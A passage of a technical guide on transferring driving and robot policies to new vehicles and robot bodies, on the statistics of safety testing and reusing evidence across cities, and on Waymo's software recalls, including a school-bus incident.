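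A model too large for the car's computer, such as Alpamayo 2 Super, needs to be distilled into a smaller student model. This is also a chance to adapt it, because the student can learn from the new car's own cameras from the start. Distillation can go wrong, however, when the teacher sees more than the student. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) studied how such a mismatch limits imitation in simulation. Suppose a teacher with six cameras brakes for a cyclist who is invisible to a student with four. The student learns to brake when its own images show no reason to, or learns to ignore the example. The operator can avoid much of this by restricting the teacher to what the student's cameras show, even if the teacher then drives a little worse. Either way, the student has to go through the closed-loop tests from the beginning.

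## Adapting a robot policy to a different body

Two cars steer and brake in much the same way, so adapting a driving model mostly means adjusting for different cameras, timing and local habits. Robots differ far more. One may have two light arms with pincer grippers, another a single heavy arm, and a third a five-fingered hand. In robotics, a policy is a model that turns camera images and joint readings into movements. Cross-embodiment transfer means moving a policy from one body to another. The transfer is zero-shot if it works without demonstrations of the task on the new robot.

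This line of work goes back to Open X-Embodiment (2023), the pool of recordings in which Xing and colleagues later found shortcuts. It helped show that training on many kinds of robot at once was worthwhile. But it aligned the different robots' gripper movements only roughly, and most models that followed still needed new recordings or an extra trained module for each new robot, according to *Cloak* (Piseno, Tevet and Liu, 2026). Newer models train on more varied data. *HoloBrain-0.5 Technical Report* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes training on over 10,000 hours of data from 15 kinds of body. *Being-H0.5* (BeingBeyond team, 2026) describes a 35,000-hour dataset covering 30 robots, nearly half of it video of people using their hands. Developers now also expect a robot to attempt tasks that nobody has demonstrated on it.

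### How one model can control several bodies

The same joint angles have different effects on different robots. Take a simple arm with two links of lengths ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ and joint angles *q*₁ and *q*₂. Its fingertip is at

$$x = \ell_1 \cos q_1 + \ell_2 \cos(q_1 + q_2), \qquad y = \ell_1 \sin q_1 + \ell_2 \sin(q_1 + q_2)$$

If another robot's forearm is 5 cm longer, the same joint angles put its fingertip 5 cm further out, which is enough to knock over a cup. Forward kinematics calculates position from joint angles, and inverse kinematics finds joint angles that reach a given position. If developers mix recordings from many robots without adjusting for such differences, the policy learns from conflicting commands.

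One remedy is a common action format. The BeingBeyond team divides commands into slots with fixed meanings, such as arm joints, hand joints and base movement, and each robot uses the slots that match its body. Two robots with the same arm but different hands then share what the model learns about the arm. Piseno and colleagues instead convert commands by matching the positions of two fingertips. The policy outputs joint angles for its original robot, forward kinematics turns them into fingertip positions, and inverse kinematics finds the angles that put the new robot's fingertips there.

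The model may also need information about the robot it controls. The text prompt for π0.7, the 2026 successor to π0, specifies whether commands are joint angles or gripper positions but does not describe the robot, so the model presumably has to identify the robot from images and joint readings. HoloBrain-0.5, from Horizon Robotics, receives a geometric description of the robot, calculated from the standard file that lists its links and joints. Identical joints may be described as turning about the x-axis in one file and the z-axis in another, so Lin and colleagues rewrite every file to make each joint turn about its own z-axis.

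### Moving a task to a robot that has not done it

Physical Intelligence published the most striking result in April 2026. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, had recorded laundry folding mostly on small, light two-armed robots. They had no folding data from their pair of UR5e arms, which are longer, much heavier and harder to control precisely. π0.7 nevertheless folded shirts on the UR5e arms with 80% success. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, who knew the small robots well but had never folded a shirt on the UR5e, steered the same arms remotely and succeeded 80.6% of the time in three attempts each. (Thirty attempts cannot give exactly 80.6%, so the paper leaves out some detail of the count.)

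The operators had no practice, so the policy matched skilled people's first attempts, not what they could do after a week. The policy had also trained on recordings of the UR5e doing other tasks, such as putting a bag in a backpack, so only the combination of robot and task was new. Ai and colleagues put success on such combinations at 60–80%, compared with over 90% for many tasks in the training data. At 80%, a station that folds 60 shirts an hour would need a person to step in about 12 times an hour.

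The policy adapted its movements to the UR5e. Operators of the small robots tilt the gripper to pin cloth against the table, but on the UR5e the policy gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits that arm better. Performance improved when a second model generated pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later, which the policy used as goals. The second model ran on four data-centre graphics processors, which a small operator may not have.

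Transfer gets harder as the robots' bodies differ more. When several kinds of robot had demonstrated a table-setting task, the company's older models also transferred it well, but they fell well behind π0.7 when a task moved from the small two-armed robot to a single UR5e arm.

Success is much lower in *Being-H0.5*. The BeingBeyond team trained one set of weights on demonstrations from five robots, then gave one of them, the Adam-U humanoid, tasks demonstrated only on the other robots. It turned parcels over and moved a scanner towards them, pulled at drawers and tried to stack blocks. The team reports that it sometimes succeeded, but less often and less precisely than on tasks with Adam-U demonstrations, and gives no figure.

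In the HoloBrain-0.5 paper, Lin and colleagues tested transfer between two very similar arms, the Piper and the Piper-X. The arms have the same cameras and the same number of joint readings, so input size does not distinguish them. The researchers fine-tuned HoloBrain-0.5, π0 and π0.5 on Piper demonstrations of five tasks, then ran them on the Piper-X. HoloBrain-0.5 scored 63.3% on average, π0 27.6% and π0.5 17.4%. On the task of putting objects in a basket, HoloBrain-0.5 scored 91.5% and π0.5 scored 2.5%.

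Operators could easily make the mistake of treating such similar arms as interchangeable, and these results show that doing so can greatly reduce performance. The results are weaker evidence that the geometric description made the difference, because HoloBrain-0.5's earlier training also included the Piper-X doing other tasks, which π0.5's probably did not, and Lin and colleagues report no run without the description. They also don't report how many trials they ran.

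### Changing the arm or the gripper

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RDT2*, avoid much of the problem by keeping the gripper the same. People in more than 100 homes did chores with a camera-equipped handheld copy of a robot gripper, and the team collected over 10,000 hours of recordings. The policy learned from these recordings and from general image-and-text data, without any robot recordings. The researchers then fitted the real gripper and the same model of camera to two arms, a Franka Research 3 and a UR5e.

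With no further training, the policy picked up named objects, placed them, wiped surfaces, shook bottles and pressed keys, in new scenes with new objects. Liu and colleagues concede that the success rate was "not high", and they show the rates only in a chart. They ran 256 trials per task, far more than is usual. To check that this was enough, they ran the picking task 1,000 times and watched the measured rate settle. The rate after fewer trials always lay within one standard error of the final rate. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the final rate is an average that includes those earlier trials. The check also measures only chance variation in one laboratory, so it doesn't show whether another laboratory would get the same rate.

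Piseno and colleagues, at Stanford, also changed the robot's hand. A camera on a robot's wrist always has the gripper in view, so a policy trained with only one gripper can come to depend on its appearance. Their method, Cloak, uses the robot's geometry and joint angles to calculate which part of the image the gripper covers. The model processes the image as 256 small squares, leaving out those that the gripper mostly covers. During training, Cloak also randomly distorts the outline of the hidden area so that the policy does not learn the shape of one gripper.

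The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on recordings from a single gripper, with and without Cloak, and tested each version 48 times on each body. They also tested LAP, another group's model for zero-shot transfer. The scores are average progress through four tasks, with standard errors of about 3 to 5 points.

| Body | π0.5, gripper visible | LAP | π0.5 with Cloak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original gripper | 89.3% | 87.9% | 88.0% |
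| New gripper, same arm | 69.0% | 60.9% | 85.1% |
| New arm and gripper | 69.5% | 68.5% | 86.3% |
| Five-fingered hand | 54.4% | 60.2% | 81.8% |

Hiding the gripper barely reduced performance on the original body and preserved most of it on the others. A policy trained without the wrist camera scored only 36.5% even on the original gripper, so removing the camera is not a solution. Without the random distortion, the score on the five-fingered hand fell from 81.8% to 65.1%.

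Piseno and colleagues conclude that the hand's appearance is the decisive obstacle to transfer, while the HoloBrain-0.5 test suggests that geometry is. These findings are compatible because the experiments controlled for different things. The π0.5 and Cloak versions at Stanford both used the fingertip conversion, which had already dealt with geometry. The two Piper arms had identical cameras, so geometry was the main remaining difference. An operator who changes both the arm and the hand should expect problems with both geometry and appearance.

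### What carries over and what does not

The order of steps in a task transfers well. The Adam-U attempted the steps of parcel scanning in the right order even when it failed. The parts of a model that recognise objects and interpret instructions also seem to need little retraining. In a simulation with five demonstrations per task, the BeingBeyond team froze the image and language parts of its model and trained the rest. The model succeeded 77.1% of the time, compared with 81.8% when the team trained all the weights. When the team also froze the part that generates movements, success fell below 20%. The experiment shows which skills need new demonstrations, but it does not directly test a change of body because the simulated tasks use a single type of arm.

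Precise motion transfers less well than coarse motion. Without demonstrations on the Piper-X, HoloBrain-0.5 scored 91.0% on that arm for putting objects in a drawer but 42.5% for placing a phone on a stand. In a separate test, after training on about 300 hours of data from both arms, it scored 96.0% and 66.9% on tasks with the same names. The lack of Piper-X demonstrations seems to have lowered the phone score much more than the drawer score.

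These are progress scores, which give credit for unfinished work. In the phone task, positioning the stand earns 20%, grasping the phone 40% and placing it 40%, so a robot that never got the phone onto the stand could score 60%. An operator should ask for the share of attempts that the robot finished.

The evidence on contact forces is mostly indirect. Lin and colleagues still plan to add touch and joint forces as inputs. Liu and colleagues copied their gripper's exact shape to keep contact consistent between the handheld device and the robot, which suggests they did not expect grip to transfer otherwise. Cloak covers only jobs that two fingertips can do, and Piseno and colleagues make no claim about skills such as turning an object within the hand. None of the five groups measured how well a policy's grip or pushing force carried over to a heavier arm.

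All these results come from the models' developers, on tasks they chose themselves. The BeingBeyond team reduced one source of bias by running its main comparison blind, so the person scoring each attempt did not know which model was controlling the robot. π0.5 comes closest to a common baseline because four groups tested it on their own robots, but each was comparing it with its own model and had little reason to optimize π0.5's performance. Operators can also look for their model in RoboArena, a distributed evaluation of general robot policies, and RoboChallenge, a large evaluation on real robots whose published recordings come from four types of arm. A good result in either would be stronger evidence than a developer's own figure, though it would still not cover the operator's gripper and objects.

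### From first trial to retest

Before the policy moves the robot, the operator should check that the robot's description file is correct. Lin and colleagues compared each rewritten file with the original at the rest position and two other positions. An operator can do a similar check on the physical robot by commanding a few positions and measuring where the fingertip ends up.

The operator also has to set the delay. Most of these policies plan a short run of movements at a time, and the robot keeps carrying out the old plan while the model computes the next one. The new plan must therefore begin *d* steps ahead, where

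$$d \ge \left\lceil \frac{t_{\text{inference}}}{t_{\text{control}}} \right\rceil + \text{safety margin}$$

π0.7 takes up to 127 milliseconds to compute a plan. The UR5e accepts a command every 50 milliseconds, so *d* must be at least 3 plus the margin. The company's smaller robots accept one every 20 milliseconds, so *d* must be at least 7 plus the margin. If an operator moved the policy from the UR5e to a smaller robot and kept the old setting, the robot would jerk each time a new plan took over. According to *Being-H0.5*, it is safe to overestimate the delay but not to underestimate it.

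**Zero-shot trial.** The first trial should use soft or cheap objects. Ordinary control software should limit force and working area, and a person should be at the stop button. Piseno and colleagues ended each trial after 60 seconds, or earlier if the hand was at risk of damage. A strict speed limit can cause failures of its own, because the arm lags behind the positions the policy expects. With π0.7, the operator can request a slower run in the prompt. It helps to fix the object layouts in advance and have a skilled person attempt the same layouts by remote control. If the person also fails, the gripper or the camera position is probably unsuitable, and more training won't help.

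**Diagnosis.** As with the driving models, the best way to find the cause of a failure is to change one thing and keep the rest the same. The table includes failures from these experiments and others that follow from how the policies work. The row on force is based on reasoning, not a published result.

| What the robot does | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Misses by a similar distance every time | Wrong geometry or camera calibration | Measure the fingertip at known positions |
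| Approaches well, then fumbles once its hand fills the wrist view | The policy relies on the old gripper's appearance | Hide the hand in the image, or refit the old gripper |
| Jerks at regular intervals | Delay set too short | Log when each new plan starts |
| Trembles, especially in new light | Unfamiliar images | Restore the old lighting or camera position |
| Does the right steps but places things badly | Fine control did not transfer | Score each step separately |
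| Drops or crushes objects, or triggers the arm's protective stop | Wrong grip or contact force | Log motor currents with light and heavy objects |
| Smoothly does a different task | A shortcut from the old data | Change the instruction and keep the scene |

If the geometry and delay are right and the robot still fails, it needs demonstrations on the new body. The BeingBeyond team collected 30 to 60 minutes of demonstrations per task. Liu et al. and Lin et al. each used 200 per task, or a little over an hour of recording at 20 seconds each. The recordings should concentrate on the steps that failed and vary the layouts and camera angles, because the policy can learn a new shortcut if every recording has the same viewpoint.

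This amount of data can be enough for a very different body. Lin and colleagues had no data from the Unitree G1 humanoid in their original training set, but after a limited set of demonstrations HoloBrain-0.5 averaged 70.2% on three tasks, compared with 11.0% for π0.5 after the same demonstrations. On the hardest task, handing a bag to a person, HoloBrain-0.5 scored only 27.7%. Even on familiar hardware, a policy can do worse on objects missing from its demonstrations. After 200 demonstrations, RDT2 folded shirts like those in the recordings 77% of the time and unfamiliar shirts 51% of the time.

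Freezing the image and language parts saves computing and seems to reduce performance only a little, but it also keeps any accidental or planted faults in them.

Fine-tuning can make a policy worse. Lin and colleagues built a second version of HoloBrain-0.5 that chooses movements from a fixed set of codes. It averaged 87.8% on seven tasks before fine-tuning and 69.7% after fine-tuning on 200 demonstrations of each task. Its score for placing an empty cup fell from 91.0% to 37.5%. The main version improved from 79.7% to 94.5% with the same data. The operator should keep the original weights and test both versions on the same layouts in random order, with a scorer who does not know which version is running. A handful of trials cannot distinguish an 80% success rate from a 90% one, so the operator should choose the number of trials based on the size of the difference that matters.

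The retest should cover the robot's old tasks, if it will still do them, and how it behaves when something goes wrong. Testers should put a padded dummy hand in the robot's path, block the camera and cut the connection to the model, and check each time that the arm stops.

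## How much testing is enough

A robot arm that fails to stop for a hand once in every 20 times, on average, still has about a 60% chance of passing ten tests out of ten. An operator that has adapted a model to its own machine therefore has to decide how many passes to require and, because some tests put people at risk, what order to run them in. The supplier's results can reduce new testing, but usually by much less than the operator hopes.

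### From recordings to unsupervised service

Operators usually give the model control in stages, so that cheap tests catch most faults before anyone could get hurt. They should write down the condition for passing each stage before seeing any results, because it is easy to settle for a weaker one afterwards.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it misses | Reasonable condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
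| Recorded data | Missed objects, wrong distances, slow outputs | Errors that build up once the model steers | Every type of scene meets its limit, including the uncommon ones |
| Closed-loop simulation | Collisions and stalls that the model's own movements cause | Anything the simulator gets wrong or leaves out | No serious failure in the listed scenes, and a check of the simulator against real runs |
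| Closed track | Real braking, grip and delay, and whether the fallback takes over | The variety of ordinary traffic | Stopping distances match the simulation, and the fallback works in every trial |
| Silent running beside a human driver | Unfamiliar scenes on the real route | What would have followed from the model's choices | People have reviewed every serious disagreement, and new kinds have become rare |
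| Supervised service | How the model drives among people who react to it | Failures that the supervisor prevented | Few takeovers, and none that would have ended in serious harm |
| Unsupervised service | The actual rate of harm | Very rare events, until the fleet has driven a long way | Expansion in steps as event-free miles accumulate |

On a track, testers can stage the same dangerous event repeatedly. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) describes such a test with an electric van on a controlled route in Wisconsin. Researchers moved a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart across the van's path while a safety driver drove and braked. They then took moments from before and during each crossing and had the model choose between the driver's actual path and the opposite one, such as driving on when the driver had braked. This safely tests whether a model prefers the right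 action, but not whether it would have stopped the van in time, so the operator still needs runs in which the model brakes.

In silent running, the model receives live images and plans a path while a person drives. The model's plan doesn't control the car, so this is an open-loop test on a real road. It cannot expose a small speed error that grows with each new plan, the fault that made one of the Toyota team's planners crash more often. But it is very good at finding scenes that nobody thought to include in the recorded tests.

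Crash counts from supervised service can make a model look safer than it is, because a careful supervisor takes over before a mistake becomes a crash. A simple count of takeovers doesn't separate the needless ones from those that prevent a death. The operator can recreate each takeover in simulation and let the model continue, to see what would probably have happened. The operator also has to keep supervisors alert, since people tend to stop watching a machine that rarely fails.

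### What a run without failures proves

If a machine fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model passes all *n* independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, where 3 is the rounded natural logarithm of 20. The approximation is good once *n* is more than about 30. For the robot arm, ten passes in a row rule out only failure rates above 26%, and it takes about 60 to rule out rates above one in 20.

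By the same arithmetic, showing that a car has fewer than one event per million miles takes about three million event-free miles. If one event happens, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million miles, and with two events to 6.3 million. Ten cars that each drive 1,000 miles a week would need almost six years to cover three million miles.

A single operator cannot realistically drive enough miles to establish how often the worst outcomes occur. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. Showing that a driverless fleet has a lower death rate would take about 250 million miles without a death, or 50 years of driving for 100 cars that each cover 50,000 miles a year.

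These figures also assume that the trials are independent and that the system stays the same. A car that drives one sunny route 10,000 times meets far fewer situations than a car that drives the same distance on varied routes and in varied weather. Updates are a bigger problem, because miles on an old version are weaker evidence about the new one. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, found three software versions in 11 months of crash reports from Waymo, the American robotaxi company. An operator that drives a million miles a month and retrains monthly never collects three million miles on one version.

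Operators can measure more frequent events instead, such as hard braking or minor crashes. Jang counts about 5.6 reported Waymo crashes per million miles, while an earlier study of 25.3 million miles found 11 insurance claims, or 0.43 per million. A fleet can therefore measure its rate of reported crashes about 13 times faster than its rate of claims. But the operator has to assume that a model with fewer minor crashes also has fewer serious ones. That is plausible for one model on familiar roads but less so after the model is moved, when a new kind of serious crash may appear without an increase in minor ones.

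### Reading a small result

The published planner in the Toyota experiment succeeded in 74 of 90 simulated events, or 82%. A standard way to put a confidence interval on such a share is Wilson's formula, where *p̂* is the measured share, *n* the number of trials, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

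If a planner handles 74 of 90 test events, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is roughly 73% to 89%. Its true failure rate could therefore be anywhere from about one event in nine to more than one in four. The interval accounts only for chance, not for the team's choice of difficult events.

Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many trials. An interval of two percentage points either side of 82% would take about 1,400 events. Telling an 80% success rate from a 90% one takes about 200 trials of each version, if the operator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Running both versions on the same scenes and comparing them scene by scene can reduce that number. Liu and colleagues ran 256 trials per task as a compromise between reliability and labour, which gives an interval of at most about six points either side.

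### When the simulator is wrong

A simulator can run thousands of trials overnight, but a larger sample reduces only the error that comes from chance. If the simulated brakes are better than the real ones, 10,000 runs will give a precise but inaccurate estimate of how the real system performs.

One remedy is to run some events both in reality and in simulation and use the pairs to correct the rest. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, a study led by NVIDIA, do this with a formula that statisticians call a control variate:

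$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(F_i - \beta G_i) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta G'_j$$

*F* is the real result, such as the closest distance to another vehicle, and *G* is the simulated result for the same event. There are *n* such pairs, plus *k* further events that exist only in simulation, with results *G′*. The first sum measures how far the simulator is off, and the second adds the information from the extra runs. The constant β sets how much the simulator counts. With the best β, the variance of the estimate is

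$$\frac{\text{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\rho^2\right)$$

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. With no correlation, the formula falls back on the real trials alone.

Adding simulated tests helped much more for driving than for a four-legged robot that had to follow speed commands. At intersections, where the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.995, 138 paired events and 781 simulated ones gave as narrow an interval as 807 real events would have. For the robot, the correlation between simulated and real errors was only 0.07, so 400 extra simulated runs reduced the variance by 0.3%. An operator cannot tell beforehand how much simulation will help. It needs paired real and simulated tests from its own system, because a simulator that matches the supplier's car may not match the operator's truck.

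*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) apply a closely related method to robot arms. In *Beyond Binary Success*, the testers draw a large set of layouts, run them all in simulation, and repeat a random few on the real arm. If they instead picked the layouts that are easiest to set up, the correction would be wrong for the others. Luo and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their method, which assumes that the test events are a fair sample of what the machine will meet, although companies tend to collect interesting or dangerous ones.

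Simulated pedestrians are another source of error. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of them follow fixed rules or make a single decision to cross, whereas real pedestrians hesitate, lose patience after a long wait, turn back halfway or start to run. A driving system trained only with simple pedestrians may respond dangerously to real ones. The paper presents a pedestrian model that reproduces ten such behaviours and that developers can fine-tune to local traffic. Fine-tuning could matter a good deal when a driving system moves to a new area, because pedestrians who expect drivers to yield behave differently from those who do not. The operator would still need local observations to do it.

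### Events too rare to wait for

A model's average score over ordinary driving can be excellent even if the test never included the kind of event that kills someone. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method estimates average performance, not the worst cases. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van in one of every 10,000 street drives. A test of 1,000 drives will most likely contain no such event, in which case the result will be the same whether or not the model can handle it.

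The operator can stage the event instead and calculate the overall rate from two numbers:

$$\Pr(\text{crash}) = \Pr(\text{event}) \times \Pr(\text{crash} \mid \text{event})$$

If the car stops in all 300 staged events, the probability that it crashes when the event occurs is below about 1%. Multiplying this by how often the event happens gives less than one crash in a million drives. Showing the same through random driving would take about three million drives. The staged result depends on the dummy moving like a person and on the estimate of how often the event happens, which has to come from the target city, not the source city. It also covers only the events on the operator's list, so the operator has to find the others through silent running and early service.

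### Counting the supplier's miles at a discount

Because event-free miles are so expensive, the operator will want to use the source system's record. A power prior is a statistical tool for counting old evidence at a discount. It raises the likelihood of the old data, *L*, to a power *a* between 0 and 1 before combining it with a starting prior, π₀:

$$\pi(\lambda \mid \text{source}) \propto L(\lambda \mid \text{source})^{a}\, \pi_0(\lambda)$$

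Here λ is the rate of events per million miles. For events that happen independently, raising the likelihood to the power *a* has the same effect as multiplying both the source events and the source miles by *a*. A Jeffreys-type prior, a common choice when there is little other knowledge, adds half an event to the count. The estimate is then

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{0.5 + a\,x_S + x_T}{a\,m_S + m_T}$$

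where *x* counts events, *m* counts millions of miles, and *S* and *T* stand for source and target. Suppose the source system had 2 events in 10 million miles and the target system has had none in its first million.

| Weight *a* | Source evidence that counts | Estimate per million miles | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.50 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 events in 1 million miles | 0.35 | 1.2 |
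| 1 | 2 events in 10 million miles | 0.23 | 0.5 |

If the operator has to show fewer than one event per million miles, it fails at a weight of 0.1, begins to pass at about 0.17, and passes easily at a weight of 1.

No formula determines how much weight to give the source operator's record. Statisticians can estimate the weight from how well the source and target records agree, but a million miles without an event provide very little evidence of agreement. If the target's true rate were 0.2 events per million miles, it would have an 82% chance of no events in its first million miles, and at five times that rate the chance would still be 37%.

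A high weight is most misleading when the target has a hazard that the source did not. Suppose both cities share hazards that cause 0.2 events per million miles, and the new city also has trams, which cause another 0.8. After 10 million miles and 10 events in the new city, an operator using a weight of 1 would still estimate 0.63 events per million miles, while a weight of 0.1 would give 0.97. The true rate is 1. It is better to estimate a separate rate for each hazard and count source miles only for the shared ones. The operator can identify these from the comparison of the two systems that it already needs for choosing which claims to retest.

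Real data suggest that cities differ enough to justify a low weight. Jang estimates that Waymo had 2.9 reported crashes per million miles in Phoenix, 7.0 in San Francisco, 7.2 in Los Angeles and 10.2 in Austin. The gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, because Jang had to estimate each city's recent mileage from its share of all the miles Waymo had ever driven, which likely understates the miles in a newer market such as Austin. Even so, Phoenix's crash rate would have been a poor predictor of Austin's.

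Jang blends each city's own rate with the average of all four, using a method from insurance. The weight on the city's own record is

$$Z = \frac{m}{m + K}$$

where *m* is the city's mileage and *K* depends on how much cities differ compared with the random variation within each. Phoenix gets a weight of 0.46 and Austin 0.12, which implies that *K* is about 56 million miles. On this calculation, a city would need 56 million miles before its own record counted for half.

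Jang also tried to predict crash rates for cities with no record from their similarity to the four in road layout, pedestrian activity and past crashes. For Boston, the prediction was 1.2 crashes per million miles, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 8.3. The 1.2 looks far too low, since San Francisco, Boston's closest match, had a rate of 7.0. The calculation presumably leaves out the effect of the software version that did most of Waymo's driving. The width of the interval is more useful, because it shows that even with 116 million miles from elsewhere, the method could not determine whether a new city would have a lower crash rate than Phoenix or a higher one than Los Angeles.

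*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) replaces the weight with judgements that an engineer may find easier to defend. In its example, a car that drove in a city through autumn and winter then drives there in spring and summer. The assessor is 90% confident that the new season is no more dangerous than the old, partly because difficult scenes make up 9% of driving, down from 14%. The assessor is also 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in fewer than one scene in 10,000. The method then takes the least favourable result across all priors that fit these judgements.

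In this example, 1,000 failure-free scenes from winter raised confidence about as much as 120 from summer. Added to 200 failure-free summer scenes, they raised the confidence that the car fails in fewer than one scene in 1,000 from 84% to 90%. More winter driving would add less and less, because the assessor's starting judgements limit its contribution. The example keeps the car and its software fixed, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave updates to future work. An operator that has changed the vehicle or retrained the model therefore cannot use this eight-to-one ratio. The method would also fail in the case with trams, because the belief that the new place is no worse would be false. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), an earlier study of the same family of methods, also found that prior knowledge helps substantially only when the car's design gives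 strong reasons to expect safety before road testing.

### Checking an old guarantee in a new place

Some suppliers may provide a calculated guarantee as well as a test record, for example that a drone reaches its landing point safely at least 95% of the time. The guarantee rests on assumptions about how often the camera system makes errors of each size. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, developed a way to check whether those assumptions still describe the system in a new environment. It has three steps:

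1. **Model the errors.** The researchers divide the machine's possible positions into small squares. In each square they record many camera estimates and calculate a range for the probability of each size of error.
2. **Calculate the guarantee.** Software works out the lowest probability of success for any system whose errors fall within those ranges.
3. **Compare the new place.** They record estimates in the new environment and calculate which error probabilities are now plausible. The share of these that falls inside the old ranges is the confidence that the old guarantee still applies.

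Suppose the old range for the probability of a correct estimate in one square was 90% to 97%. If 70 of 100 new estimates are correct, hardly any plausible value of that probability falls inside the old range, so the confidence for that square is close to zero.

In a test on a simulated agent that had to reach a target without hitting a barrier, the method separated all four unchanged environments from all ten altered ones. The calculated guarantee was a success rate of at least 69% from the starting corner. Confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78 in the unchanged environments, where the agent succeeded every time, and 0 in the altered ones, where it succeeded between 2.5% and 51% of the time.

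The altered environments were easy to recognise, though, because each added a constant error of at least 2.45 units to the agent's estimate of the target's position, and the agent counted as arriving only within 2 units of the target. Peper and colleagues left out smaller errors because they could not clearly label those environments as changed or unchanged, but an operator is most likely to need help with those cases. They also report the median over all squares, which can stay high even if errors have become much worse in almost half of them, including those beside the barrier.

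The method assumes that the machine's braking and steering are known, so the second step must also be repeated for each new vehicle. It is also hard to scale, because dividing two position coordinates into 24 intervals each gives 576 squares, but doing the same for six variables would give 191 million cells. For now, an operator can apply the idea without the software by listing the error rates that the supplier's guarantee depends on, measuring them on the target system, and treating the guarantee as void if any new rate falls outside the old range.

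### Carrying a search for failures forward

Operators can also look for failures deliberately. In one common method, they train a second model as an adversary that controls, say, a pedestrian in a simulator. The adversary receives a reward for causing a collision and a small penalty for each unlikely movement, so it learns to find plausible crashes. The training takes a lot of computing, and developers usually start over when the system changes.

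Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, reused earlier searches. Their adversary scores each possible movement with a weighted mix of old and new scores:

$$Q(s) = w_0(s)\,Q_{\text{new}}(s) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i(s)\,Q_i(s)$$

*Q*ᵢ holds the scores that an adversary learned against earlier system *i*, *Q*_new is learned from scratch, and the weights *w* depend on the situation *s*. If an old adversary is useless in some situation, training can push its weight there towards zero.

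They tested this on a grid game and on a simulated car approaching a pedestrian. The car had a blind spot that shrank over ten versions, to imitate a product that improves. Reusing old searches cut the training needed to match a fresh search by up to half in the grid game, and by a factor of more than ten for some versions of the car. Retraining only the last layer of the previous adversary worked well at first but ended up worse than a fresh search in three of the four sets of tests.

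A move to a new vehicle is closer to the harder case, in which the systems were about equally good but failed in different ways. In the grid game version of that case, the basic method needed more training than a fresh search. It helped only after the addition of a step that learned to translate between situations, so that a failure on the car's left could suggest one on its right. These experiments were small, with one car, one pedestrian and simple driving rules. Their most useful lesson for an operator is to ask the supplier for its failure searches but still use part of the computing budget for a fresh search, because the old ones concentrate on the old system's weak spots.

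Later work reuses failures. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) searches for scenes in which an updated system behaves better or worse than the previous version. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) starts from one known failure, identifies its cause, and generates a family of scenes that keep the cause and vary everything else. If a car hit a pedestrian because it lost track of her behind a bus, the scenes might have different weather, speeds and streets, but the pedestrian would always be hidden. The method also checks that each new crash has the same cause, since a car can hit the same pedestrian for an unrelated reason. Engineers rerun the family after an update. If the car passes the original scene but fails many of the variants, the update has not fixed the cause.

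## Watching a fleet that runs one model, and repairing it

Some faults survive every test before release and appear only after the machines have driven millions of miles. The operator must then notice the fault, keep it from hurting anyone while engineers look for the cause, and repair every machine without adding a new fault. The best public record of this work comes from Waymo, which filed at least five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026. Waymo runs its driving system in 15 US cities (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*) and on two generations of hardware, the fifth and the sixth. Because the fleet belongs to a single company, its recalls show how faults spread across copies of the system and across places, but not how they pass from one firm to another.

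In the United States, a recall is a formal notice of a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator. Nobody has to bring a car in to fix a software fault. Waymo writes its own filings, so the causes in them are its own account. The filings describe the whole driving system, which includes maps and ordinary code as well as learned models, and a reader can't tell from them whether a fault was in the weights. In its filings on school buses, floods and construction zones, Waymo reported that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect. A software fault is in every copy, whereas a bad batch of brake hoses may affect only a few of the cars in a recall.

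### School buses

On 22 September 2025 a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report, according to its notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

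Waymo's engineers found a cause that month. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company explained that its system had long had features to keep a car from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. These features had caused no known trouble around school buses until the software release of 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the system predicts other road users' behavior. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Testing only the new prediction method or only the old features could easily have missed this.

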